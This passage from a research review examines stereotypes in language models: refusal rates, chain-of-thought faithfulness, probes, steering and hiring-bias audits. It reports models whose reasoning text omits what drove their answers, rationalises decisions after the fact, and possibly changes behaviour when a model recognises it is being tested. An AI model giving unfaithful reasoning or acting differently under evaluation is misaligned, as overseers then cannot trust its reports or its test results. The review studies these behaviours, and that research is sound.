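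Refusals complicate the results on race. Claude refused 21% of all its trials, gpt-oss-20b 19% and o3-mini 6%, while DeepSeek-R1 refused once and Qwen never did. Nearly all the refusals came from the three race tests, in which either rule requires the model to call one racial group unpleasant. Lee and Lai left refusals out of the main analysis because they were much longer than ordinary responses. But Claude refused roughly four in five race trials with the stereotypical rule and only one in seven with the opposite rule. Its comparison is therefore unbalanced, and the few stereotypical trials that remain may not be representative.

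On the gender tests, however, Claude refused only 13 times and still showed the reverse pattern, so refusals cannot be the whole explanation. Lee and Lai think Claude's safety training is the likely cause. Their analysis of the text gives this some support, since Claude considered whether the task involved bias in 88% of its reasoning, compared with less than 4% for the other models. But Claude did this more often when the rule went against the stereotype, and on these tests it wrote less in those cases. Lee and Lai conclude that reasoning about bias does not explain the differences in length.

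Claude also recognised the test: the abbreviation "IAT" appeared in 16% of its reasoning, compared with 0.05% of DeepSeek-R1's and none of the text from the two open models. Nobody outside OpenAI could check o3-mini, the model with the most consistent token gap, because the company did not make the model's reasoning available. The 16% is a minimum, because a model can recognise a test without naming it. If Claude behaves differently when it recognises a test of bias, its results are a poor guide to how it would treat an ordinary job application. Lee and Lai did not compare trials in which Claude named the test with otherwise identical trials in which it did not, so their data do not show whether its behaviour changes.

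### Scoring the reasoning for bias

In *Evaluating Social Biases in LLM Reasoning*, Wu, Tao and colleagues (2025) gave BBQ questions to two DeepSeek-R1 models, one built on Llama 8B and the other on Qwen 32B. They had GPT-4o score each reasoning step for bias, from 0 (none) to 4 (extreme).

One question describes a Muslim person and a Mormon person fleeing just before a bomb explodes, and asks who probably planted it. The smaller model first wrote that this was uncertain. It then wrote "Wait" and brought up Mormon teachings against violence and extremist groups in some Muslim communities. After another "Wait", it chose the Muslim person. Wu and colleagues often found this shift from neutral to biased reasoning in wrong answers to questions about age.

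Reasoning behind correct answers mostly scored 0, but it sometimes contained one or two biased steps. In some of these cases the model mentioned a stereotype, rejected it and returned to the passage, which is the closest the reasoning text comes to what Daniel did. Neutral reasoning that ends in a fair answer looks like Ruth's case, but the stereotype could have been active without appearing in the text.

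To test whether the biased steps affected the answer, Wu and colleagues took questions that the DeepSeek-R1 models had got wrong and gave the reasoning to ordinary versions of Llama and Qwen. They supplied either the full reasoning or a version without the steps that had scored above 0 for bias.

| Model reading the reasoning | Its own earlier answer | Correct with full reasoning | Correct with biased steps removed |
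|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | correct | 5% | 57% |
| Qwen 32B | correct | 16% | 88% |
| Llama 8B | wrong | 2% | 12% |
| Qwen 32B | wrong | 2% | 54% |

The content of reasoning text can therefore change an answer, at least when another model reads it. This goes against the strongest version of Kambhampati and colleagues' objection, that the content does not matter. But the table probably exaggerates the role of stereotypes. GPT-4o was given the correct answer while scoring, so it may have marked steps as biased because they led to the wrong answer. Removing such steps would raise accuracy whether or not they contained stereotypes. Wu and colleagues did not remove an equal number of unbiased steps for comparison, and in the first two rows the models had already answered correctly without any help.

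Rajwal, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Do Biased Models Have Biased Thoughts?*, measured how often biased reasoning and biased answers occur together. They prompted five small models, none specially trained to reason, to explain their answers to BBQ questions. A larger Llama model then judged whether each explanation was biased. The correlation between biased explanations and biased answers was below 0.6 for every model and kind of bias. For age, nationality and social class, it ranged from about 0.30 to 0.56. Rajwal and colleagues conclude that, "unlike human beings", models with biased decisions do not always have biased thoughts.

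A correlation of 0.56 between two yes-or-no labels is stronger than it sounds. If 20% of a model's answers were biased and the judge marked 10% of its explanations as biased, the correlation would be only 0.67 even if every marked explanation came with a biased answer. The labels were also rough, because Rajwal and colleagues counted every wrong answer as biased, including answers that went against the stereotype. Mistakes by the judge lower the correlation further. The contrast with people is doubtful too, since they can also give neutral-sounding reasons for a biased choice, as in Uhlmann and Cohen's police chief experiment.

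Rajwal and colleagues also inserted explanations into the prompt. Unbiased explanations generally made the answers fairer, and biased ones made them worse. Unbiased explanations helped a model less when another model had written them. Together with Wu and colleagues' result, this suggests that biased text is often sufficient to produce a biased answer. The modest correlations suggest that a model can also give a biased answer without it.

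### First guesses and long reflection

If a model has to overturn a stereotyped first guess, its reasoning should be longer than when its first guess is right. *The First Impression Problem* (Dang, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that reasoning was longer after wrong first guesses in counting, logic and mathematics. The paper calls the first guess an "internal bias", but these guesses were not about social groups.

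Researchers measured the model's initial guess by making it answer each question 64 times without reasoning. They then let it reason normally and compared the results. The reasoning was 21% to 43% longer when the guesses were further from the reasoned answer. For example, DeepSeek-R1's initial guess for the number of times "r" appears in "strawberry" was two. When it reasoned, it spelled out the word and correctly counted three, but then wrote that it might be making a mistake and kept checking.

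The models took about equally long to reach their *first* reasoned answer whether the guess had been good or bad. The extra reasoning after bad guesses came later, when the models reconsidered an answer they had already found. This suggests that question difficulty alone doesn't explain why worse guesses were followed by longer reasoning.

Two experiments on a 14-billion-parameter model support a causal explanation. In one, Dang and colleagues deleted the question from the prompt as soon as the model had reached an answer. This cut the remaining reasoning by 31% to 54%, while accuracy fell little on the easy tasks and rose somewhat on the hard ones. In the other, they trained the model on false statements about questions whose answers it had guessed well. Its reasoning grew to 455 tokens, compared with 356 after training on unrelated false statements. Training on true statements about questions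 it had guessed badly shortened the reasoning from 601 tokens to 412. The model's attention to the question was also more than four times as high just before it wrote a word such as "Wait", which may be how the first guess kept coming back.

People similarly slow down when a stereotype and the base rates favour different answers. In both people and models, the delay does not show which answer is right, since the models kept doubting correct answers. Bago and De Neys collected a person's first and final answers within the same attempt at a problem, whereas Dang and colleagues took the model's immediate guess from separate runs, although they found traces of it in the model's hidden states while it processed the question.

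Their finding may explain why BBQ answers in *Investigating Thinking Behaviours of Reasoning-Based Language Models for Social Bias Mitigation* got worse only when the reasoning contained several words such as "Wait". If a model's immediate guess is "the grandfather" and its reasoning concludes "cannot be determined", each time it reconsiders the question it has another chance to switch back to the guess. Nobody has tested this on stereotypes as Dang and colleagues did on counting. A researcher could collect 64 immediate answers to each BBQ question and check whether the reasoning is longer when most of those answers are stereotyped.

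### When the text leaves out what drove the answer

Researchers call reasoning text *faithful* if it reports what actually led to the answer. *FaithCoT-Bench* (2025) distinguishes two kinds of unfaithful text. One is written to justify an answer the model had already reached. The other gives steps that look sensible but have no real connection to the answer. Either kind could hide a stereotype.

Researchers usually test whether a model's reasoning text reveals what influenced its answer by planting a hint in the prompt. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, traces this method to Turpin and colleagues (2023), who added misleading features to prompts, such as a pattern in the positions of the right answers in the examples. The models' answers followed these features, but their explanations did not mention them. Chen and colleagues (2025) tested newer reasoning models with six kinds of hint. When a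 hint had changed the answer, the reasoning text acknowledged it 25% of the time for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1.

Models trained to reason still seem to describe what influenced their answers more often than other models do. In *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (Chua and Evans, 2025), DeepSeek-R1 described the influence of a cue 59% of the time, compared with 7% for a DeepSeek model without such training.

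Young repeated the hint test on 12 open models. Each answered 498 multiple-choice questions, first without a hint and then with each of six hints that pointed to a wrong answer. The models switched to the hinted answer in 10,276 cases. They acknowledged the hint in 40% to 90% of these cases, depending on the model. They did so most often when the hint was presented as coming from a stolen answer key (79%), less often when it was presented as a professor's opinion (54%), and least often when it was presented as the model's own earlier answer (36%).

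These percentages depend heavily on the method. DeepSeek-R1 scored 75% in Young's study, almost twice its score in the study by Chen and colleagues, probably in part because Young's hints were more explicit. Classifying the same 10,276 cases differently raised the overall rate from 70% to 83%. Whether researchers check the reasoning text or the final answer matters even more. In a rougher keyword count, about 88% of reasoning texts mentioned the hint, but only 29% of final answers did. Anyone who sees only the final answer, as with o3-mini, misses most of what the model wrote about the hint.

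A stereotype is probably harder for a model to report than a hint, because the hint is a sentence in the prompt that the model can quote, while the link between "old" and "slow with computers" is in the model's weights and isn't stated in the application. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) reports that models also rationalise answers to ordinary questions with nothing planted in them. Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, found that applicants' race and gender shifted some models' hiring decisions without appearing among the stated reasons.

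A model may even settle on a decision before it writes anything. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) studied how two small reasoning models decide whether to use a software tool to answer a request. They trained a *probe*, a simple classifier that reads hidden states, to predict the decision. The probe's prediction just before the first token of reasoning matched its prediction at the end of the reasoning more than 80% of the time.

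Esakkiraja and colleagues then pushed the hidden states towards the opposite decision, which changed what the model did in 7% to 79% of cases, depending on the model and the task. Its reasoning often justified the new decision. For example, one model was asked to play a children's song with a tool that could only set the volume. It originally explained that it could not play the song, but after the push it argued that the right response was to set the volume to 100. Because the researchers kept pushing while the model wrote, the experiment does not prove that the early state alone fixed the outcome. But it shows that a model can write plausible reasons for a decision without mentioning its cause, and a stereotype could affect an answer in the same way.

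Reasoning text sometimes does reflect how a model reaches its answer. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) used probes to track two large models' leading answers as they reasoned. On easy questions that mainly required recall, the probes could often detect the final answer almost from the start, long before the text revealed it. On difficult science questions, the answer emerged in the hidden states and the text at a similar pace, especially in DeepSeek-R1. When a model writes that it is reconsidering, it may well be doing so, because reversals such as "Wait" occurred almost entirely in responses where the leading answer changed substantially inside the model, though not reliably at the same moment.

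*Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites evidence that reasoning tends to be faithful when a model needs it to reach the answer. The text is therefore least trustworthy for stereotyped answers, which models can often give without reasoning. The small Qwen model seems to need its reasoning to reach "cannot be determined", since it did much worse on BBQ's ambiguous questions when it had to skip that reasoning. Its text may be a better guide to how it reached that answer, but it could still omit a stereotype that was active while the model wrote it.

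## What remains inside the model when the answer is fair

If a model's weights are public, researchers can search its hidden states for a stereotype that does not appear in its reasoning text. The three main methods for doing this support different conclusions.

### Reading, steering and swapping hidden states

Suppose a model, like Ruth and Daniel, gives the 63-year-old woman 8 out of 10 for ability to learn. Researchers could train a probe on the model's hidden states for a thousand other applications to tell applicants over 60 from younger ones. If the probe then correctly classifies this woman as over 60, the hidden states for her application contain information about her age. That is expected, because the application included her date of birth, and it doesn't show that her age affected the rating.

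Steering tests whether a piece of information can affect the answer. Researchers usually average the hidden states for two sets of prompts, such as applications from older and from younger people, and subtract one average from the other. They then multiply this difference, v, by a chosen strength, α, and add it to the hidden state h while the model reads a new application, so that the model continues with h + αv. If the rating drops from 8 to 5, the difference between old and young can change the rating. When α is large, though, the hidden states are ones that no real application would produce.

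Researchers can study what a model normally does by swapping hidden states between prompts, a method also called activation patching. They run the model on two applications that differ only in age, copy the hidden state at one layer from the older applicant's run into the younger applicant's, and let the model finish. The model computed the copied values itself, so they have their natural size. If the younger applicant's rating falls, the model ordinarily uses something in those values.

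| Method | What a positive result shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Probe | The hidden states contain the information | Whether the model uses it |
| Steering | A change in this direction can alter the answer | Whether it does so at its normal strength |
| Swapping | The copied numbers normally contribute to the answer | What else they contain besides the information of interest |

### Recognising a group is not stereotyping it

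A model's hidden states will differ between descriptions of men and women even if it has no stereotype of either, since it has to choose between "he" and "she". It would be better evidence of a stereotype if describing the applicant as a woman also made the hidden states more like those for someone described as incompetent.

Fuentes and Mueller (2026), in *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?*, looked for this kind of shift in three small open models. They averaged the hidden states for sentences such as "I've studied this topic in depth for years" and subtracted the average for sentences such as "I'm just starting to learn about this topic". This gave them a direction for expertise, and a hidden state's position along it is its expertise score. They then gave the models 2,000 questions about 20 occupations, each followed by a remark about the user, such as "For reference, I'm a woman".

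The score mostly matched expectations. It was higher for adults than for children, and higher when the user's job was relevant to the question. The score also affected decisions. When Gemma 2B, the smallest model, judged 111 CVs for an IT job, steering it towards expertise raised the share of applicants it would hire from 49.6% to 74.6%, and steering it the other way lowered the share to 24.8%.

The evidence that the score depends on race is weaker. Fuentes and Mueller write that a larger Gemma model gave high scores to Hispanic, Black and low-income users, contrary to common stereotypes about competence. But in the caption to the same results, they report no significant differences by gender or race. Hiring rates did not differ significantly between groups either. Their method is still better suited to finding a stereotype than a probe for race is, because it measures a trait.

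In *Fairness Mediator*, Xiao, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained probes to detect stereotyped associations inside LLaMA chat models. They gave the models unfinished sentences such as "The violence was carried out by a", and the probes learned to predict from the models' internal activity how likely each religious group was to come next. When the researchers adjusted this activity to make the groups more equally likely, bias scores on BBQ fell by as much as 84% on average. These associations therefore probably contributed to biased answers, but it is unclear whether they are also active when a model answers fairly.

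### Race in admissions decisions

In *On the Effectiveness and Generalization of Race Representations for Debiasing High-Stakes Decisions*, Nguyen and Tan (2025) swapped hidden states to find out how two small models use race. The models read invented university applications that listed grades, clubs and recommendation letters, and only the name suggested the applicant's race. Gemma 2B admitted 62.0% of applicants with White names and 49.8% of those with Black names.

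A whole hidden state contains an applicant's grades as well as their race, so copying all of it would show little. Nguyen and Tan searched for a part that they could copy separately, called a *subspace*. For two applicants, a source and a target, they combined:

New hidden state = target's hidden state outside the subspace + source's hidden state inside it

Training adjusted the subspace until this swap changed decisions the same way as putting the source's name on the target's application. On new applications, the swap and the name change led to the same decision up to 85% of the time in Gemma and 72% in Llama 3.2 3B, compared with about half the time by chance.

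Nguyen and Tan then replaced each applicant's race information with the average across races. On their scale, 0 means applicants with the same qualifications always get the same decision, whatever their race. Gemma's score fell from 13.54 to 5.75 for admissions and from 8.55 to 5.31 for hiring. Telling Gemma not to discriminate had raised its admissions score to 19.60.

Race was therefore affecting Gemma's decisions at its natural strength. However, these models were openly biased, and the swap does not show what they associated with each race. The subspace also depended on the prompt's format. The subspace from admissions also reduced bias in hiring, but when the researchers listed the same details about university applicants as bullet points, averaging race cut Gemma's acceptance rate from 41% to 4%. Hidden states may therefore encode race differently in different formats. If the same is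 true of stereotypes, a probe could miss a stereotype in a new kind of prompt.

### Equal approval rates, different hidden states

In *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, Tripathy and Buckmann (2026) tested Google's Gemma 3 12B on 1,500 pairs of mortgage applications. The applications in each pair had the same income, loan, credit score and county, but one had a typically White name and the other a typically Black name. The model had to answer with a single letter, for approve or deny. Its approval rates were nearly equal, at 27.27% for applications with White names and 27.13% for those with Black names, and it decided differently in only 22 pairs.

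The average difference between the hidden states for the Black and White versions had a length of almost zero in the first layer, grew to about 1,200 by the second-to-last, and dropped to about 8 in the last. Tripathy and Buckmann conclude that the model amplifies information about race, then suppresses it just before answering.

These changes in length may have little to do with race. The difference was about 1% of the size of the hidden states both in the middle of the model, where it began to grow, and near the end, where it peaked, so the hidden states themselves must have grown at a similar rate. The drop in the last layer could also come from a general rescaling before the output. In that layer, the paired hidden states pointed in slightly less similar directions, whereas suppressing race should have made them more alike.

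Tripathy and Buckmann tested steering on 32 applications with White names that the model had approved, adding the average Black–White difference to their hidden states. In layers 18 to 24, adding 40 times the difference turned almost all the approvals into denials. If the difference is about 1% of the hidden state, this addition was about 40% of it. The smallest addition they tried was five times the difference. In the paired applications, where the difference has its natural size, changing the name changed 22 of 1,500 decisions, with 12 favouring the White name and 10 the Black name.

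Applying the same difference in the other direction had much less effect. Pushing approved applications with Black names towards the White average produced few denials. Since this push was equally large, the result suggests that the earlier denials were not just caused by disrupting the model. Pushing denied applications with Black names towards the White average produced few approvals, though it should have produced many if the direction simply ran from good to bad credit risks.

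The pattern reversed in Qwen 2.5 14B, where steering worked best on applications with Black names. A shared stereotype of Black people as worse credit risks would not easily explain this. In Llama 3.1 8B, steering made the output incoherent before it reliably changed any decisions.

As a control, Tripathy and Buckmann also steered with differences between names from the same racial group, which changed far fewer decisions. But these differences were much smaller, so multiplying them by 40 produced weaker steering.

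Size may also explain another of Tripathy and Buckmann's results. Steering in the later layers had little effect, although the difference was largest there. To test whether the late difference still mattered, they took it from layer 46 and added it at layer 24. At only ten times its original size, it turned every approval into a denial, and they conclude that it contains information relevant to the decision. But the difference at layer 46 is much larger than the one at layer 24. If it were ten times as large, adding it at 10 times its size would be as big a change as adding layer 24's own difference at 100 times its size. Scaling both to the same size would show whether the late difference has an effect that its size doesn't explain.

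The experiments show that a strong change related to race can alter Gemma's decisions, but they are poor evidence that Gemma normally overrides a stereotype about Black borrowers. The model wrote no reasoning text, so reasoning cannot have made its approval rates equal.

Models that interpret images give clearer evidence that an association can be present without determining the answer. For *Vision-Language Models Suppress Female Representations Under Ambiguous Input*, Marin-Llobet, Henniger and Banaji (2026) generated more than 800 pictures of workers whose sex was not visible. They compared the models' hidden states for each part of a picture with those for words such as "father" and "mother". For babysitters, the hidden states were often closer to those for female words, but when four models had to guess the worker's sex, they answered "male" for 72% to 97% of the pictures. Across occupations,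 female associations were strongest in the middle layers and then weakened, while male associations kept strengthening.

In one example, a model reasoned in writing about a picture of a florist. It noted that flower shops are typically associated with women, added that the job was not specific to either gender, and guessed "male". That guess probably reflects a general tendency to answer "male", and it was no fairer, even though the reasoning looks like override. The researchers measured hidden states at the image positions, not where the model writes its answer, so the fading does not prove that the model suppressed the association while producing its answer.

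### When the model does not recognise race

Daniel can correct his rating only because he notices that the applicant's age is affecting it. Sun, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Aligned but Blind*, argue that post-training can make a model less likely to notice race. They used 9,232 prompts to test Llama 3 70B, before and after post-training, for stereotypes that link Black people with weapons, guilt and negative traits. They asked the model directly how far it agreed with such a link, and tested it indirectly by having it pair "black" and "white" with words such as "revolver" and "wallet".

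| | Biased answers before post-training | Biased answers after post-training |
|---|---|---|
| Direct questions | 49.6% | 8.1% |
| Pairing words with "black" and "white" | 64.1% | 91.4% |

Random pairing would give 50% in the second row, so post-training made the pairings much more one-sided. When the prompts used names such as "DeShawn" and "Jake" instead, only 38.5% of the post-trained model's pairings were biased. The names made it obvious that the task was about race, and the model's pairings then went slightly against the stereotype.

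Sun and colleagues used the smaller Llama 3 8B to test how the model represented "black" and "white". They copied the hidden states for these words from the pairing task into a new prompt, where the model had to classify a hidden word as referring to race or colour. Hidden states from the post-trained model shifted the answer towards colour, by almost exactly as much as when the pairing task had explicitly mentioned colour. Hidden states for the names shifted it towards race. In the model without post-training, the hidden states for "black" and "white" did not strongly favour either reading.

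They then copied the hidden states for "black" and "white" from the phrase "Race: black and white" into the pairing task. This lowered the share of biased pairings from 97.3% to 71.2%. The copying worked best in the early layers and had little or no effect after layer 18. Further training on 431 examples that treated "black" and "white" as racial terms lowered the share to 42.4%. Both results support the idea that recognising race reduces the bias.

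Llama's failure to recognise race loosely resembles failed detection in the Quad model, although in that model people fail to detect which key is correct, not what the task is about.

If Llama read the words as colours, its pairings may not have expressed a racial stereotype. Many revolvers are black, and "black" has gloomy meanings in English that do not involve people. Sun and colleagues count a pairing as biased whenever someone could plausibly take it as racial. That standard makes sense for judging whether an answer could cause offence, but not for identifying which association produced it. Post-training might have kept the racial meaning inactive, which would be closer to prevention than to a failed override.

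The smaller model also gave biased answers to 61.1% of direct questions, compared with 8.1% for the larger one, so it is unclear whether the two models correct for race in the same way once they recognise it.

Reasoning could help a model that has missed the racial meaning of "black" and "white", since the model might write that these words can refer to people. But in tests by Apsel and Jones, reasoning did not change Claude's score for dark skin and unpleasant words.

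### Hidden states with and without step-by-step prompting

Pearman and colleagues came closest to testing directly what reasoning does to a stereotype inside a model. They gave five open models questions about gender from BBQ and three other benchmarks. All the questions followed the format of BBQ's ambiguous questions, so "unknown" was always correct. One question was whether it was more accurate to describe a new male coworker as dominant or submissive. In the reasoning condition, they added "Let's think step by step" and let the model write up to 200 tokens before taking its answer.

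On BBQ, this raised the share of "unknown" answers from 43.2% to 76.1% in Llama 8B and from 64.5% to 94.8% in Mistral 7B. The other three models, all Qwen models, did not improve consistently across the benchmarks. The paper gives conflicting figures, so it is unclear how these three changed. For Qwen 7B on BBQ, "unknown" answers fell from 98.5% to 97.3% in one table and from 95.2% to 55.1% in another.

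Pearman and colleagues looked inside only the three Qwen models. They started with *attention heads*, the components that determine how much a model draws on each earlier token. At each position where a head gives "dominant" a weight of a and "submissive" a weight of b, (a + b) × log(a / b) is added to the head's score. Weights of 0.3 and 0.1 add about 0.44, and equal weights add nothing. Certain clusters of heads gave more weight to the stereotypical word when the model gave a stereotypical answer, but weighted neither word more heavily when it answered "unknown". Step-by-step prompting made attention more balanced overall.

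Pearman and colleagues then trained probes to predict from the hidden states whether the model had chosen a stereotypical, counterstereotypical or "unknown" answer. Most probes did well with and without step-by-step prompting, even in layers where the heads showed little bias. They conclude that gender bias remains in the hidden states and that reasoning changes the model's behaviour only superficially.

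The probes do not support this conclusion, because any model that has chosen an answer must represent that answer somewhere. A brain scanner that could tell that Ruth and Daniel were each about to write 8 would work equally well on both, and it would not reveal that "slow with computers" had come to Daniel's mind. Similarly, a probe that correctly predicts "unknown" shows only that the model has chosen "unknown".

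According to the paper's appendix, the researchers added the model's choice to the prompt and then took the hidden states at that answer. They acknowledge that leakage in the probe data may have inflated the probes' accuracy.

A probe's high accuracy can also be misleading when almost all the model's answers are the same. On the BBQ questions used to test the probes, Qwen 7B answered "unknown" about 98% of the time without step-by-step prompting. Always guessing "unknown" would therefore have matched about 98% of its answers, while the probe at one layer matched only 91.8%. Pearman and colleagues excluded some results for Qwen 32B for a similar reason.

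On StereoSet, the benchmark with the coworker question, the answers varied more, but the test set had only about 40 questions. Step-by-step prompting made the probes for Qwen 7B less accurate in all four layers, with the largest drop from 92.5% to 61.5%. For Qwen 32B, probe accuracy rose in two layers, fell in one and stayed the same in one. The researchers suggest the drops could mean that reasoning weakens or changes bias-related information. But a probe could also do worse simply because the reasoning text makes the hidden states more varied.

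A more basic problem is the choice of models. To find out what remains after reasoning makes an answer fair, researchers need a model that answers more fairly when it reasons. But on StereoSet, step-by-step prompting made both Qwen 2.5 models choose "unknown" less often. Llama and Mistral improved much more on BBQ, but the researchers did not report on their hidden states.

The reasoning text better supports the view that some of the improvement was superficial. Pearman and colleagues used classifiers to sort 27,308 pieces of reasoning and found explicitly biased statements only on the newest benchmark, which they believe the models had not seen in training. Some reasoning about BBQ's ambiguous questions also repeated parts of the disambiguated versions word for word. The models had probably seen BBQ before and may have learned that "unknown" was often the right answer.

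### The missing comparison

No published study appears to have taken a model whose answers became fairer with reasoning and measured a stereotype's activity inside it with reasoning on and off. Pan and colleagues compared the same models with and without reasoning, but they did not examine hidden states. They found that when reasoning led to different answers for two versions of a person, the answer for one version typically stayed the same while the other shifted to the opposite answer. This finding does not establish whether a stereotype caused the difference.

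Comparing a model's hidden states with and without reasoning would not show whether reasoning had removed a stereotype, because reasoning text changes hidden states whatever it is about. A probe might tell the two conditions apart by the style of the text alone. For this reason, *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode* (2026) switched reasoning off in Qwen3 14B when studying its hidden states on different tasks.

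A better experiment would measure a trait, as Fuentes and Mueller did with expertise. Researchers could give a model BBQ's question about the 85-year-old and the 22-year-old at the book club, and measure how strongly its hidden states link the older person with forgetfulness during the reasoning and just before the answer. They would compare the results with those from the same question about two people of the same age.

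If the link stayed as weak as in the comparison question, that would suggest prevention, provided the measure works in this format. If the link became strong but the model still answered "cannot be determined", that would suggest override. To confirm override, the researchers could double the link's strength and see whether the model then answered "the 85-year-old".

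## Hiring and medical decisions under realistic conditions

Word lists and BBQ questions make it fairly obvious that stereotypes are the subject, while a job application or a doctor's notes usually do not. Models that override stereotypes should therefore become less fair when race or age is one detail among many and nothing alerts them to it. The extra detail should matter less for models that prevent stereotypes from being activated.

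Studies of hiring and medical decisions test two kinds of reasoning. Some researchers ask a model for a short rationale, usually one to three sentences, before it decides. Others switch on the model's trained reasoning, which is much longer. Results for one kind may not hold for the other.

### Company details in the prompt

Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, tested commercial models such as GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and four open models from Google and Mistral. The models read real résumés from the IT sector and decided whether to interview each applicant. Versions of each résumé differed only in the name and pronouns, which suggested a Black or White man or woman. Every prompt included one of four instructions against discrimination, two of which also warned against favouring disadvantaged groups.

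With only these basics in the prompt, the models treated applicants of different races and sexes almost equally. Karvonen and Marks then added details that a real employer might include, such as Meta's name, the office locations and a description of company culture from its careers page. With these details, and when limited to answering "yes" or "no", the three leading commercial models chose Black applicants 6 to 9 percentage points more often than White applicants with the same résumé. In Mistral's model, the gap grew from 2 points to 11. Whenever a bias appeared, it favoured Black applicants over White ones and women over men. Deleting the passages about diversity from Meta's description made little difference.

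This is only partly what override predicts. The extra details did bring out a bias, but the prompt still warned the models not to discriminate, and that warning no longer worked. The bias also ran against the usual stereotypes about who is competent.

Some of the change may come from how selective the models were. Without the company details, the four open models accepted 86% to 95% of applicants, which left little room for a gap. Mistral's acceptance rate fell from 87% to 40% in the realistic version. If a model's ratings of applicants follow a bell curve, a preference that produces an 11-point gap at a 40% acceptance rate would produce a gap of about 6 points at 87%. The actual gap at 87% was 2 points, so selectivity probably explains only part of the increase. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (Webster, 2025) describes a more extreme version of this problem. In an audit of eight AI platforms, several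 that looked relatively unbiased could not tell relevant from irrelevant experience.

Asking for one or two sentences of reasoning removed the racial gap in the Meta version, but the gap returned when the prompt told the models to accept only the top 10% of applicants. Comparing the same model with and without the request for reasoning isolates the effect of that request. But in the top-10% version, Karvonen and Marks had to replace Claude 4 Sonnet with the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet because the newer model rejected almost every applicant.

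They also tested Claude 4 Sonnet with its trained reasoning, under a looser limit of 20 interviews for more than 200 applicants. It chose Black and female applicants 10 to 11 points more often. Bias can therefore persist with trained reasoning, but the same test wasn't run with reasoning off, so we can't tell whether reasoning increased or reduced the bias.

For 63 résumés, Claude's decision changed with the applicant's apparent race or gender, but its reasoning never mentioned either. In one pair, it decided that Tamika Williams's government and military experience was transferable and offered her an interview. It rejected Todd Baker, whose résumé was otherwise identical, partly because his experience was mainly in government and the military. Participants in Uhlmann and Cohen's police chief experiment shifted their criteria in a similar way. To study such cases, *Thought Branches* (2025)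 generated 500 reasoning texts for each version of a résumé and measured how much each type of sentence changed the chance of a "yes".

### Editing race and gender in the hidden states

Karvonen and Marks then tried to make the open models ignore race and gender by changing their hidden states. As in steering, they subtracted averages to get a direction for race, using short, invented scenarios about Black and White people, and another for gender. While the model read a résumé, they moved its hidden states to the midpoint between the two groups. For a hidden state v, a direction u of length 1 and a midpoint b, the edit was:

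New hidden state = v − (v · u − b)u

If the two groups average 2 and 6 along the direction, the midpoint is 4. A hidden state at 5 would move to 4 and stay the same in every other respect.

The edit usually reduced the gaps to less than 1 percentage point and always to less than 2.5. It also worked when the only clue to race was an alumni network, such as that of Howard University, a historically Black university, or Georgetown, a mostly White one. Nguyen and Tan's subspace had failed when they changed the format of an application, but these directions, found using invented scenarios, also worked on real résumés. However, the edit lowered scores on a general knowledge test by 0.1 to 3.7 points and, in the realistic version, raised one Gemma model's acceptance rate from 54% to 67%.

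The result is good evidence that information about race and gender affected decisions despite the instructions. It does not show that a stereotype was active, because the edit hides the group itself and so blocks categorization, the step before activation. The edit also does not remove anything from the weights. Karvonen and Marks point out that an edited model might still associate nurses with caregiving.

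An exploratory analysis in Karvonen and Marks's appendix bears more directly on whether reasoning only overrides stereotypes. When models wrote a short rationale, features related to race and gender were easier to find by tracing back from a point about 70% of the way through the layers than from the final output. The researchers suggest that the models may reason about these characteristics internally and suppress that reasoning in what they write. They draw no firm conclusion because they examined few models and could have picked out patterns that happened to fit.

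### Résumés without names and audits in disguise

In *Small Changes, Big Impact*, Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026) used résumés without names. They took 100 job advertisements from Singapore, generated a résumé for each, and added languages, activities, volunteering and hobbies that suggested a man or woman of Chinese, Malay, Indian or Caucasian background. For example, one version mentioned Mandarin and a robotics club, and another mentioned Malay and traditional dance. Eighteen models compared each version with a plain résumé, or scored every version out of 100.

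Versions suggesting Chinese and Caucasian men generally did best, and those suggesting Malay and Indian applicants did worst. Membership in a robotics club may reflect an applicant's skills, but in a separate check where only the languages differed, the Chinese version still won most often in all four models tested. No advertisement required a particular language, although Mandarin could be useful in a country where about three quarters of residents are Chinese.

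When asked, models could identify the intended ethnicity almost perfectly, but the hiring prompts did not draw attention to it. The override account predicts bias in this situation. But to link the bias to the disguise, Tan and colleagues would have had to test the same applicants with their ethnicity made obvious.

They also compared answers with and without a rationale of two or three sentences. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average gap between the best- and worst-treated groups rose with a rationale from 0.065 to 0.072 in direct comparisons and from 0.063 to 0.072 in scoring. But the gap narrowed in 9 of the 18 models in direct comparisons and in 8 in scoring, and widened in the rest, so requesting a rationale had an inconsistent effect. The comparison does not isolate the effect of trained reasoning, because models that reason by default could have done so in both conditions.

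Models can also show bias when they estimate pay. Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026), in *Before a Human Reads the Name*, made 12 versions of each of 2,484 résumés and had five models, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o-mini, estimate a salary. Every model gave higher estimates on average for the male versions, by 0.98% to 2.82%. The versions differed in wording as well as in names and pronouns, with men described in terms such as "decisive" and women in terms such as "empathetic". In a further experiment on 300 of the résumés, the wording affected the estimates of all four models tested. When the wording was held constant and the models played an ordinary recruiter, three of the four gave higher estimates for a male name and pronouns.

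Keita and colleagues had the models play a recruiter who was under time pressure and had no training in reducing bias. The gap persisted when the models instead played a senior expert with fairness training. Telling a model that it is in a hurry does not reduce its computation, and the study did not vary reasoning. The models wrote their recommendations in response to separate requests, so this text could not affect the salaries. In the documented DeepSeek and Llama runs, salary answers were limited to 20 tokens.

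*The Audit Decides the Verdict* (Vohra and Ravikiran, 2026) is the most direct test of whether a model's fairness depends on recognising that it is being tested. Vohra and Ravikiran gave five newer models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, applications for jobs and loans and descriptions of emergency patients. In one task, the models ranked four people whose files were identical except for names suggesting different races, and always declared a tie. In a disguised version, the files also differed in quality, and each race appeared equally often at each level of quality.

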